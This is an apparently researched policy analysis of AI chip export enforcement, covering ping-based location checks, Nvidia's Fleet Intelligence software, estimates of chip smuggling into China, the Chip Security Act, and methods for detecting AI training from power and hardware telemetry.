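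An operator can get a tighter estimate by assuming that signals travel at the usual speed of internet traffic instead of the speed of light. IAPS puts the precision of timing methods at about 10 km to 1,000 km, depending partly on the calculation used. But signals can travel faster than the usual speed, and IAPS warns that a cheat with an unusually direct private line could appear nearer than they are. An operator near a border therefore has to decide whether a tighter estimate is worth the risk that a well-equipped cheat might beat it.

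Repeated checks can also provide evidence that a chip has moved. IAPS suggests recording how long each chip normally takes to reply and looking for sudden changes. If the chips in a Hanoi data centre have always replied in 1.5 milliseconds and one starts taking 6, that chip may have moved, even though neither time is short enough to rule out a location in China. A change of internet provider could also explain the slower reply, so it is a reason to ask questions but doesn't prove that the chip moved.

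### Timing compared with other methods

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), published in September by Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares five kinds of location check:

- physical inspections, in which an inspector visits the site
- mail-in inspections, in which the owner sends in hardware for examination
- video inspections
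- inventory management tools, which keep a record of an owner's chips
- geolocation mechanisms, which use satellites, nearby networks or pings.

The study judges methods for checking a chip's location by their verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. Roughly, a regulator should be able to confirm the result, the location should be precise enough to be useful, the method should resist cheating, and it should be possible to repeat the check later.

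In an interview for *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), Feldgoise said that only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. The other methods fell short on security, and some also on verifiability or accuracy. For example, an owner who mails in a chip can install it anywhere once it comes back. A video can show the wrong building. Inventory software depends on records and computers that the owner controls.

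Satellite positioning is the obvious alternative to timing, since every phone has it. IAPS compares the three kinds of geolocation:

| Method | How it works | Typical precision | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite (GPS) | The device calculates its own position from satellite signals and reports it | 3–100 m | Poor reception indoors, easy to fake |
| Nearby networks | The device reports which mobile masts or wifi routers it can detect | 50–500 m | Usually needs an antenna on the chip, relies on insecure public systems |
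| Ping | Landmark servers time the device's signed replies | 10–1,000 km | Imprecise, needs well-placed landmarks |

Satellite signals are very faint at ground level, and the walls of a data centre usually block them. The operator could put an aerial on the roof, but that would show only where the aerial was, and a regulator would still have to trust the connection between the aerial and the chip. IAPS adds that equipment to fake GPS signals can cost as little as $200. A ping can place a chip only to within 100 km, compared with 3 metres for GPS at its best. But export enforcement mostly needs to know which country a chip is in, and for that a ping is more useful because it is harder to fake.

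#### Ten million scenarios

CSET simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the two methods that qualified, physical inspections and pings. In each scenario, it calculated what each method would cost and how many diverted chips that method would be expected to find. Pings found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as inspections in every scenario.

This is good evidence that the ranking does not depend on one favorable assumption. The ranking also makes sense because each extra site needs another visit, while one network of landmarks can check many more chips at little extra cost. But the 10 million scenarios are variations on one model rather than observations, so if the model overestimates how often smuggled chips would fail a ping, it could do so in all of them.

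Chips found per dollar is also a narrow measure. An inspector can read serial numbers, question staff and collect evidence for a prosecution, whereas a ping produces only a suspicion that somebody has to follow up. CSET therefore recommends using pings for routine checks and inspectors to investigate the leads.

It also recommends that one organisation keep a record of where each chip is supposed to be, even after several resales. Without such a record, nobody can tell whether a chip that replies from Jakarta should be there. The organisation could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party. To avoid conflicts of interest, CSET proposes that a third party certified by BIS run the servers. At first, companies could choose their own methods, and BIS could impose one after a period of testing.

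#### What a system would cost

IAPS estimated that a software system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. With 500 landmarks, that is less than $2,000 each, which seems too little for several years of service. The estimate is more plausible for a small network around the countries that smugglers use. AI Frontiers notes that the operator could rent servers from cloud companies. CSET calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial".

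In either case, the servers may cost less than following up on failed checks. If BIS checked a million chips every month and one in a thousand failed for an innocent reason, such as a broken connection, it would have 1,000 false leads a month. It would need fewer investigations than that, because many of the failures would come from the same few sites and IAPS expects regulators to monitor groups of chips rather than single ones. AI Frontiers still doubts that BIS has enough staff and money to act on what it learns.

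CSET concludes that location checks would improve enforcement by producing leads and making smuggling more expensive. It also says the checks' shortcomings have received too little attention. Nobody can predict how many smugglers the extra cost would deter.

### Chips that do not reply

A chip needs power and a network connection to reply to a location check. It has neither in a crate, on a ship or in a warehouse, and diversion often happens between the factory and the first data centre. Harapan Daily's *U.S. embeds location tracking devices in AI chip shipments* reports that American authorities hid ordinary tracking devices in selected shipments that they were already investigating. This can help build a case against a particular smuggler, but nobody could hide and follow a tracker in every box.

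Some legitimate data centres never connect to the internet, for security reasons. Even the CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for location checks, accepts that such sites would need in-person audits. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes another option, in which neighbouring systems verify one another, and says that no single method suits every case. This option can confirm that a chip is still beside its neighbours, but it would not detect a smuggler moving the whole cluster together.

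A missing reply is useful only if someone was expecting it. Suppose a licence requires a buyer in Thailand to connect 2,000 chips within 60 days of delivery, and only 1,400 reply. The other 600 may be faulty, in storage or in China. BIS would know which buyer to visit, whereas today it might not learn that any chips were missing. A smuggler can quite easily cut a chip off from the landmarks, so recording which chips should reply could matter as much as timing their replies.

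### Who is using the chip

Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* rejects location checks entirely because they cannot detect rentals. An AI chip in Singapore could be serving an American company, or it could be part of a training cluster under an intermediary with ties to China. Location checks are therefore not enough on their own, but they are still worth using. Physically smuggling a chip into China breaks a different rule from renting it to a Chinese customer, and a location check can catch the smuggling.

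Ping-based checks do not require real-time tracking, which the article also argues is not feasible on a large scale. A server that contacts each chip once a day or once a month does far less work than an ordinary website, though that does not count the work of investigating the results.

A location check does not identify the chip's user, which helps protect privacy. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, writes in AI Frontiers that a ping would reveal nothing about what a customer was doing with the chip. Customers who object to having their work inspected might accept a check that reveals only the approximate location of their hardware.

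### Stolen keys and GPU fingerprints

The method works only if nobody but the chip has its key. If a smuggler extracted the key, a computer in Singapore could sign the replies while the chip worked in China, and the timing would look correct. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute says in AI Frontiers that Nvidia's key is on the processor, where it is small and hard to remove. Extracting it would take highly specialised tools, which a government laboratory is much more likely to have than a smuggling ring.

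*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel) proposes identifying a chip by its physical characteristics instead of a key. No two chips are manufactured exactly alike, and the small differences can affect how each one behaves. A regulator could record a GPU's fingerprint before export and compare it during later checks. These differences should be much harder to copy than a key, which a thief can copy to another computer.

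In small-scale tests, Tee and Happel's prototype recognised GPUs it had measured before with up to 100% accuracy. This shows that the differences between GPUs are measurable, but not that fingerprints would work for a million chips, because a small test can miss a low error rate. If one pair of GPUs in 10,000 had indistinguishable fingerprints, a trial with 20 GPUs, which contains only 190 pairs, would very probably find no mistakes. Among 100,000 GPUs, each would match about ten others.

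Fingerprints may also have to survive ageing, temperature changes and new software. A location check would also have to connect the fingerprint with the timed reply. If measuring the fingerprint takes a second, the reply time alone can't be used to estimate distance usefully, since light travels 300,000 km in that time. Tee and Happel's method is a promising answer to key theft, but it needs more work before it is a product that an exporter could install.

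### Nvidia's location software

The technical obstacles to a basic timing system seem small. Petrie, who used to write firmware (a chip's built-in software) at Intel, thinks Nvidia could add the function with an update, because its chips already have the hardware to communicate. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* reports that the timing method has been demonstrated on H100s.

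Nvidia has been less clear in public about whether location checks are feasible. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026) relays Representative Bill Foster's account that Nvidia's representatives told him the company could build the checks, but never put it in writing. Foster is a sponsor of the Chip Security Act, which would require them. In March 2026, an industry association that Nvidia belongs to had called the bill's requirements "potentially infeasible".

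Nvidia already has a product that does part of the job. In December 2025 it announced optional monitoring software for data centres, now called Fleet Intelligence, which customers install themselves. The software was mainly meant to help them find overheating chips, wasted power and faulty parts. A small program on each server sends measurements to Nvidia's cloud service. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the service combines these measurements with communication delays to estimate where the equipment is.

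The service also uses attestation. As Nvidia described it in May 2026, the GPU provides cryptographic evidence about itself, which Nvidia compares with reference records to confirm the GPU's integrity. Attestation establishes what the chip is but not where it is, so the location estimate depends on how closely attestation is tied to the timed message. If the program on the server, rather than the GPU, answers that message, the timing locates only the server.

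On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would make the software compulsory for neoclouds outside the United States. Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips. Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that the service is free, that it monitors more than 100,000 GPUs, and that Nvidia will keep checking products at customers' sites. One American server company with a base in Malaysia told Martin it would gladly promise to install the software if that helped its customers get approval for GPUs.

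Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia had shipped roughly 10 million AI chips by the end of 2025, so the service covers about 1% of them, and a smaller share if we count chips shipped since. The chips it covers are also unlikely to be the ones a regulator most wants to find. Nvidia's *User Interface Guide* explains that the service shows computers on which the customer has installed the program and enrolled the GPUs, and while this was voluntary, a smuggler could choose not to do it.

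The new requirement could change this for some buyers, because Nvidia can compare the chips it sold with the chips that report. But a smuggler can still buy through a company that is not a neocloud. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) notes that Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts, which chips it covers or what happens to a company that refuses.

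The service is also more limited on older chips. Saturn Cloud's *NVIDIA Fleet Intelligence* says it can monitor the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, but attestation works only on the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. For an H100, Nvidia would have the customer's measurements without signed evidence to support them.

Confirming that a chip is in a forbidden location would not stop anyone from using it. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* explains that Nvidia's tracking software only observes, so the company could not switch off a GPU that turned up in China. Nvidia could probably use the data to work out how the GPU got there.

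At best, Fleet Intelligence can show that a genuine, enrolled Blackwell chip is running and approximately where it is. Voltgrid News, citing CSET, reports that ping-based checks are accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best, which is too coarse to tell neighbouring data centres apart. Nvidia says that customers can use the results in BIS audits. But Nvidia would be collecting the evidence about its own customers, a conflict of interest that CSET wanted to avoid by having a third party run the servers.

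## Chip smuggling and whether location checks should be compulsory

Smugglers moved about 466,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, according to the median estimate in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). The true number could plausibly be less than half or more than twice that. Many of the chips were powerful Blackwell models, so the estimate comes to about 660,000 H100-equivalents.

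A typical scheme begins with a lawful sale. A shell company or distributor imports the chips into Malaysia or another country where they are legal, relabels them, ships them to China and then disappears, as Erich Grunewald of IAPS explains in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A shipment may contain a handful of chips or 10,000. Selling the chips inside China is legal, so dealers can advertise openly. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion, but Techkoll reports that in late 2026 he told a hearing that some of the company's chips had ended up in China.

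### Estimating a hidden trade

Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways, once from reports of chips leaving lawful supply chains and once from the market for banned chips inside China.

Epoch AI based its diversion estimate on allegations from indictments and newspaper investigations. The smallest case involves six chips and the largest about 80,000. The allegations total 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI lowered this figure because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling. It assumed that about 25% of smuggling is detected, partly by analogy with detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). Its median estimate was 530,000 H100-equivalents.

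The 25% is little more than an informed guess, and the answer depends heavily on it. A median of 530,000 implies that known cases put roughly 130,000 H100-equivalents into China. At the ends of Epoch AI's range for the detection rate, 80% and 10%, the total would be:

130,000 ÷ 0.8 = about 160,000

130,000 ÷ 0.1 = 1.3 million

Epoch AI's full range for this method, 180,000 to 1.6 million, is not much wider, so most of the uncertainty comes from that one percentage.

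The resale estimate uses a method from Grunewald and Tim Fist, who modelled the trade for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, by multiplying the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells in a year. Epoch AI's version for 2024 assumes between 38 and 150 sellers, and between 204 and 12,000 chips per seller. The middle of each range, on a logarithmic scale, is about 75 sellers and 1,560 chips, which gives roughly 118,000 chips. Epoch AI then adds chips that buyers import without a dealer, which it puts at about 18% of the total. For the months in 2025 when the H20 was banned, it also allows for much larger dealers, because the Financial Times reported that one had sold nearly $400 million of chips. The resulting median is 700,000 H100-equivalents over the two years.

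Online listings give some direct evidence of dealers' stocks. CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The quantities sellers gave implied a total stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable, since a dealer can easily claim to have more chips than it has.

| | Chips, 2024 | Chips, 2025 | Chips, both years | H100-equivalents, both years |
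|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | – | – | – |
| Aqib Zakaria, ChinaTalk | Uses the CNAS estimate | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 378,000 (191,000–1.0 million) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 466,000 (211,000–1.1 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The three estimates are not independent, so their closeness is less reassuring than it looks. Zakaria started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI took much of its resale model from CNAS. Epoch AI also averaged its two methods, which narrows the final range. That would be reasonable if the methods' errors were unrelated, but both rely on the same newspaper investigations and sometimes count the same chips. The real uncertainty is probably greater than the table suggests.

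### What the prosecutions establish

The firmest figure is 1,776 H100s in China, from a plea deal in the case of a company called Hao Global. That is less than 0.5 per cent of Epoch AI's estimate. Most of the other allegations had not been proved in court by April 2026.

The largest prosecution concerns employees of Supermicro, an American server maker. Prosecutors allege that:

1. The employees directed an outside company, which the indictment calls Company-1, to order servers containing Nvidia chips.
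2. Supermicro sold Company-1 about $2.5 billion worth of servers, far more than it could store or use.
3. Brokers who worked closely with the employees sent most of the servers on to China.
4. As the scheme grew, it switched to Blackwell chips once they became available.

BIS put a hold on Supermicro's shipments to Company-1 long before the charges became public, so someone at the agency had noticed a problem. The indictment states explicitly that $510 million worth of servers reached China in April and May 2025. If those servers had the same mix of chips as the rest, they held about 29,000 H100-equivalents, enough for the 100-day training run of 10^26 FLOP. They probably went to several buyers, but two months of shipments in one alleged scheme could have equipped a frontier-scale cluster.

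Megaspeed is the other very large case on Epoch AI's list. When Nvidia checked the company's sites, it counted the equivalent of about 86,000 of the 136,000 chips Megaspeed had imported. Epoch AI treats the uncounted 50,000 as possible smuggling, but they could be somewhere Nvidia did not look.

The Megaspeed and Supermicro cases make up 89% of the alleged total in H100-equivalents. If none of Megaspeed's missing chips and only half of Supermicro's servers reached China, the alleged total would fall from 282,000 to about 100,000. Epoch AI calls it almost certain that more than 300,000 H100-equivalents reached China. That may well be right, but it depends on a lot of smuggling that nobody has found.

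### How BIS looks for diverted chips

BIS has four main ways to find diversion. It examines licence applications and shipping records for odd patterns, such as a new company ordering thousands of servers. Employees, competitors and banks send it tips. Companies disclose their own violations, usually in the hope of a smaller penalty. And officials posted abroad visit buyers to check that the goods are still there.

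Each has an obvious weakness for AI chips. Until November 2026 an ordinary sale to Malaysia needed no licence, so BIS had no application to examine. Smugglers will not disclose their own crimes. Overseas visits can fail because buyers usually know about them in advance. In written testimony to the House science committee, Gregory Allen of CSIS described a trick that The Information had uncovered. Smugglers who expected an inspection copied the serial numbers of servers they had already sent to China and attached them to other machines.

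BIS also has few resources for this work. Avellar blames its small budget and outdated technology, and doubts that the $450 million requested for fiscal 2027 would fully close the gap. That money would have to cover every kind of civilian technology BIS controls, yet it is less than a fifth of the value of the servers in the Supermicro case. Witnesses at a House hearing in November 2025 also complained of staff shortages, according to Medill on the Hill's *House committee warns export control loopholes are accelerating China's chipmaking* (2025).

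Avellar's guide therefore favours checks that companies can do alongside BIS without requiring many more officials. Exporters would screen buyers before a sale, and pings would monitor the chips after delivery. If a ping looked wrong, an auditor could ask for a live video tour. Inspections are expensive and labour-intensive, so Avellar would reserve them for high-risk exports.

Accredited private auditors could do much of this work. But an auditor paid by exporters has a reason not to find problems, so BIS would have to check some of the audits itself and be willing to withdraw accreditation. Auditors would also need to do more than read labels. A copied serial number would not be enough to fool an auditor who watched each server sign a new random number.

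Avellar's checks can all be voluntary, or BIS can make them a condition of a licence. The Chip Security Act would go further and require some form of check on nearly every AI chip that leaves the United States or changes hands abroad.

### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the bill in May 2025, and Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster sponsored a House version. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised text 42–0 in March 2026, according to American Compass, a conservative think tank that supports the bill. Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, proposed on 28 June adding another revised version to the House defence bill. The combined defence bill of December also contains the Act, though negotiators may have changed some of the June wording.

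The June text applies to the AI chips and computers on the American control list, related products with encryption functions, and anything "functionally equivalent or substantially similar". It exempts ordinary processors, network switches and products not for data centres, which would include the few gaming cards powerful enough to be on the control list. It also exempts chips inside the United States. A chip already abroad would need a check only if someone re-exported it or transferred it to a new party, so the Act would do little about chips that smugglers have already moved.

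Commerce could accept any of these as a "chip security mechanism":

- periodic audits or stock counts at the buyer's approved site
- periodic declarations that no chips are missing, made by an American company, its subsidiary or another organisation that Commerce considers reliable
- ping-based location checks through secure software or firmware
- other methods that Commerce decides can show "with significant confidence" that a chip has not gone to a forbidden country.

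The bill's "attestations" are statements by companies, not signed messages from chips. To make one, an American company would have to keep secure control of the chips throughout their use, repair and disposal. Microsoft could probably do this for its own data centre in Malaysia without installing any tracking software.

Under the Act, Commerce could rely on audits and declarations alone, so American Compass overstates it by describing it as requiring "location verification technology". Commerce could also set different requirements for different regions and companies, such as pings for small cloud firms in Southeast Asia and declarations for large American ones.

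If the president signed the Act at the end of December 2026, Commerce would have to recommend mechanisms to Congress by late July 2027, propose rules by late September, and have the final rules in force by the end of the year. It would then have until the end of 2028 to assess stronger mechanisms, and could take two more years to require them.

#### How the text has changed

The House bill of May 2025, published by the House Select Committee on China, defined a chip security mechanism only as one based on software, firmware, hardware or physical security. A draft from July 2025, available from the House Rules Committee, added on-site audits as an example. In Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, the blogger Laiba Rehman compares the deadlines of May 2025 with those of March 2026. With the June text added, the main changes are:

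| | May 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for basic mechanisms | 180 days | One year | One year |
| Limit on the requirement | Not compared | "To the maximum extent practicable" | As far as it is consistent with Commerce's own recommendations |
| Duty to report possible diversion | Yes, set up within 180 days | Yes, set up within one year | Commerce "may include" one |
| First assessment of stronger mechanisms | After one year | After two years | After two years |
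| Stronger mechanisms, if Commerce finds them appropriate | Compulsory | Optional | Optional |

The change to reporting may matter most. The March text required Commerce to make companies tell BIS whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not been diverted, after a reasonable time for repairs. This duty covered evidence of tampering. The June text allows Commerce to impose such a duty but does not require it. Without the duty, a company could learn that 600 chips had stopped responding and not have to tell anyone, at least until it knew enough to be violating another rule.

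Commerce may also keep a record of where each exported chip is and who uses it, and may require companies to supply the information. Rehman wants this to be compulsory, partly because the record could later help verify a treaty. Location checks also need such a record.

#### The kill-switch clause

Under the June text, nothing in the Act directs Commerce to require a mechanism that could hinder how a chip works, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". A kill switch lets someone disable a chip remotely, and geofencing stops it from working outside a chosen area. The same clause covers mechanisms that would seriously weaken a chip's cybersecurity, and location checks that need physical changes to the hardware.

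This clause protects companies less than it might seem to, because it states only that the Act does not order Commerce to require kill switches, without forbidding Commerce from requiring them. Another clause preserves Commerce's other enforcement powers under export law, and whether those powers would let it require a kill switch is a separate legal question.

Commerce could also waive any part of the Act if it found that the checks unduly burdened American competitiveness and were inconsistent with national security, and that its other powers had not dealt with competition from foreign chips. It would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative explanation.

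### Would the checks be worth the trouble?

Supporters of the Act argue that even a fairly expensive network of landmark servers would cost very little compared with the trade it is meant to disrupt. Transformer cites an IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. This is more believable than the figure of less than $1 million for several years. The chips in the Supermicro case cost about $31,000 each, including their servers, so running the largest network for a year would cost about as much as 400 of them.

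Installing the software and following up failed checks would add to the cost. But the benefits could be large, because BIS currently depends so much on tips and luck. The CSET comparison of pings and inspections suggests that even an imperfect check would produce useful leads. Smuggling would also become more expensive, because a smuggler would have to steal a key, keep a decoy cluster running or explain missing chips, rather than just set up a shell company.

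Supporters also argue that location checks could help exporters. The 2025 bill suggested that reliable checks could allow the government to loosen controls and approve larger, faster shipments to friendly countries. Under the June text, Commerce would recommend such changes, but none are guaranteed, so a company would have to pay for the checks before knowing what it would get in return.

#### Whether the industry can do it

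In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other American chip companies, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) quotes Foster as saying that Nvidia's representatives told him in private, "yeah, of course we can do this".

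Foster wants the bill to pass, and Nvidia did not respond when journalists asked it to confirm the account. But less than three weeks later the company announced that it would require many foreign cloud companies to use its location-estimating software, which makes Foster's version easier to believe.

The association could still be partly right. Nvidia's software does not provide signed evidence for older chips such as the H100, and a company with less advanced security features may find pings harder to add. The association's objection is stronger against a universal ping requirement than against the Act, which allows audits and declarations and requires only techniques that are feasible when it becomes law.

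In July 2025 the association and other industry groups asked for a full review of technical feasibility before Congress imposed anything. The June text provides for much of what they wanted, including consultation with companies and a cost analysis. The review would come after Congress passed the mandate but before Commerce decided what the mandate required.

#### Security and lost sales

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* opposes the 2025 bill on security grounds. The bill would have required the government to consider adding features that check what a chip is computing, slow it down or switch it off. Any such feature could be disastrous if an attacker gained control of it, because the attacker might be able to disable a whole data centre.

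The June text deals with the worst of this by ruling out any instruction to require kill switches. A location check that only signs random numbers would give an attacker much less to exploit, although badly written software could still let one in. A central record of where the world's AI chips are would also be valuable to thieves and foreign intelligence services, and relying on audits instead of pings would not solve that problem because auditors keep records too.

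Nvidia is more worried about its customers' trust, according to Transformer. Foreign buyers may not want chips that report to American servers and could turn to Huawei, which would leave fewer of the world's chips under American control. Chinese officials have already questioned the security of Nvidia's products. Huawei cannot yet supply enough chips for these buyers to switch, but the argument will become stronger if its production grows, or if buyers think the United States will demand more intrusive checks once the software is installed.

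#### Critics who want stricter terms

Rehman has the opposite complaint, that the Act is too slow and its inspections too weak. "Periodic" audits need not be random or unannounced, and a buyer who knows the date can prepare for it. The copied serial numbers that Allen described show the problem is real. Commerce could fix it by writing rules that require surprise visits, which the June text does not prevent.

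But Semafor reported in August 2026 that the administration that would write those rules opposed the Act and the two other chip bills, while three conservative groups were urging House leaders to pass them. Every "may" in the June text therefore matters more than it would under an administration that supported the bill, because a reluctant Commerce Department could recommend annual declarations for most companies, leave out the reporting duty and still comply with the law.

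### What evidence could settle

A trial could show within months whether location checks are feasible. Commerce could ask several chip companies to run pings at data centres in Malaysia and Singapore, publish how many honest sites failed, and pay outside experts to try to fool the system. The June text already calls for an estimate of the cost of defeating the mechanisms on a large scale, but only as part of the assessment due after two years. That estimate would be far more useful before Commerce chose its first mechanisms.

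Surprise audits could also improve the smuggling estimates. Inspectors could visit a random sample of foreign data centres and compare the chips there with sales records. The share missing would give an estimate of diversion that does not depend on which cases journalists happened to find. This estimate could replace the 25% detection rate that Epoch AI's model relies on heavily. The sample would have to include shell companies with no data centre, since most of the missing chips may have gone to them.

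Deterrence is harder to measure. Smuggled chips have sold in China for roughly one and a half to two times their original price, and effective checks should raise that premium or reduce the number on sale. But prices also depend on American policy. If the government lets more H200s into China, demand for smuggled ones will probably fall whether or not the checks work.

Nvidia's new requirement could provide some evidence about lost sales if the company publishes how many cloud firms refuse the software and what they buy instead. A low refusal rate would be encouraging, but not conclusive while chips are so scarce that buyers will accept almost any terms.

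Better data will not settle how much business the United States should give up to keep chips out of China. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told Transformer in 2025 that location checks make sense only if the government still wants to restrict China's access, and that its position might change. The White House has since allowed H200 sales, while Congress is preparing to ban Blackwell sales for 18 months.

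## Checking what chips are used for

A company can keep its chips in an approved data centre but rent them to a foreign developer, who uses them to train a forbidden model. A location check would not reveal this violation, so detecting it requires checking what the chips are computing.

### What the verifier needs and what the operator must protect

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how a verifier could check AI projects that use thousands of chips for months. Companies would declare their large clusters and what they ran on them. The verifier, which could be a regulator, a rival government or an international body, would check that the declared work happened as described and followed the rules, and that the clusters did no other large-scale work.

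For most proposed rules, the verifier has to establish some or all of these facts:

- total compute: how many operations went into a model
- type of work: whether the chips were training a model, running one, or doing something else, such as simulating the climate
- identity of the model: which model the chips trained or ran, and whether it is the one that passed a required safety test.

The operator can't prove all this by opening its files to the verifier, because anyone who copies a model's weights has the model, and the training data, code and settings are also trade secrets. Baker and colleagues therefore propose doing the sensitive checks on a trusted cluster, a small set of computers in a guarded room. The verifier can rely on the results because it supplies and runs the computers, while the operator controls what leaves the room, so that only a short answer such as "pass" or "fail"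 gets out.

### Cloud records

Cloud companies already record which chips each customer rents, for how long, how the chips connect to one another, and how much power and bandwidth they use. As Ansari notes, they need this information for billing and detecting fraud, so a regulator could start using it at once.

Billing records can put an upper limit on how much training a customer has done. If a customer rents a million H100-days, the chips can perform at most:

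1,000,000 × 86,400 seconds × 10^15 FLOP per second = 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP

That rules out a 16-bit training run of 10^26 FLOP but not an 8-bit one, because the chips are twice as fast at 8 bits. Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim in which cloud companies would add up each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning at set fractions of a legal threshold, without having to look at the customer's code.

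A customer can get around this by using several cloud companies. Ansari cites a calculation that training BLOOM, an open model that took 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP, could have been recorded as 58 separate jobs of 10^22 FLOP. The companies would have to pool their records to notice the full training run. The method also fails when a developer owns its data centre, because the developer then writes its own records.

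### The rhythm of training in a power meter

A power meter outside the operator's control provides evidence that does not depend on the operator's honesty. Total electricity use shows roughly how much computing a site could be doing, but not what kind, since a climate simulation can draw as much power as a training run. The pattern of power use over time is more informative. In each training step, all the chips calculate and then exchange their results, so their power use rises and falls together about once a second. Power use does not follow such a regular cycle when chips are serving users, because requests arrive and finish at different times.

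Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, built a detector for this beat. The beat drifts when a chip overheats or a network link slows down, so a search for one fixed frequency loses it. Their method divides five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second frames and measures the strength of each frequency in each frame. It then finds the path through the frames with the highest score:

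score = (total strength along the path − penalty for changes in frequency) ÷ number of frames

A training run leaves a strong path that bends slowly from frame to frame. Random fluctuations can be strong in one frame, but they rarely line up with those in the next.

In simulated data centres, the detector caught at least 96% of training runs when the operator was not trying to hide them, with false alarms in 1% of five-minute windows. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one-second averages, detection fell to 32%.

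Kimpson and colleagues also tried eight ways to hide the regular beat of training steps. Mixing in other work failed completely, even when training made up only a fifth of the load. Random pauses between steps hid 24% of windows at best, and at that setting training took more than two and a half times as long. The only effective method was to vary the work in each step by an extreme amount. One version hid 73% of windows without slowing the chips, but the model learned less from the same data. In a test on a small language model, reaching an equally good result took 93% more compute.

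Watching for longer helps. Over a full day, the detector caught at least 87% of the runs that used this trick, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%. If inspectors ran this test daily at each of the roughly 140 data centres that exceeded 100 megawatts in 2023, they would get about one false alarm a week. The runs the detector missed might stay hidden on later days too, since a run whose rhythm is hard to detect one day may be just as hard to detect the next.

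In April 2026 Ansari found no published false-alarm rate for detecting training by its power use. Kimpson and colleagues now provide one, but it comes from simulations, which use their own model of the power drawn when serving users. Power use in a real data centre could be noisier. Other programs with a regular cycle of about a second would also set off the detector, so an alarm is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove that anyone was training a model.

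### Classifying work from hardware signals

Programs called classifiers can learn to recognise AI training from a combination of measurements, such as power, network traffic and memory use. Ansari reports that classifiers reached 95% accuracy across ten model designs, but the users in those tests had no reason to disguise their work. Ansari found no systematic test involving users who did.

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine readings that Nvidia's GPUs already provide, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed, to detect AI training. They took each reading once a second during 1,404 runs of 162 different jobs on nine kinds of GPU. Their classifier told training from other work with 98.2% accuracy and mistook other work for training about 3% of the time.

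They then ran five rounds of attack and defence. The attacker tried 20 families of methods for disguising training, such as adding idle time, imitating cryptocurrency mining, or mixing training with up to 20 times as much ordinary use of a model. After each round, the defender retrained the classifier on the new methods. In the last round, the attacker had a copy of the classifier and trained only while the copy put the probability of training below 30%. These attacks escaped detection up to 94% of the time. After retraining on similar attacks, the classifier caught all the attacks it had been trained on and between 43% and 87% of new ones of the same kind.

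So a regulator would have to keep its classifier secret and update it often. Large training runs may be easier to catch than these worst cases suggest. The disguises that were hardest to detect ran on single GPUs. When disguised training used several GPUs, the classifier caught at least 99.6% of it, partly because the traffic between GPUs is hard to hide. But the largest of these tests used eight GPUs, and a frontier run uses tens of thousands.

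Rahman and Tajdari also argue that physics gives the verifier an advantage, because training on a piece of text takes about three times as much energy as running a model on it. The difference helps only if the verifier knows how much text the chips processed. Otherwise, an operator could hide training by claiming that its chips had served three times as many users as they had.

The method works only if the readings are genuine. A cloud customer usually cannot change them, but the owner of the hardware can record the readings from a lawful job and play them back while a forbidden one runs. A better classifier would not solve this problem. Rahman and Tajdari say that monitoring an owner would require protected readings, signed messages and a guarantee that nobody has replaced the monitoring software.

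Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 instead of using the chip's own readings. The probe took 10 million readings a second for five seconds at a time. From 930 recordings of 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work, their classifier distinguished between training a model, running a model and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data.

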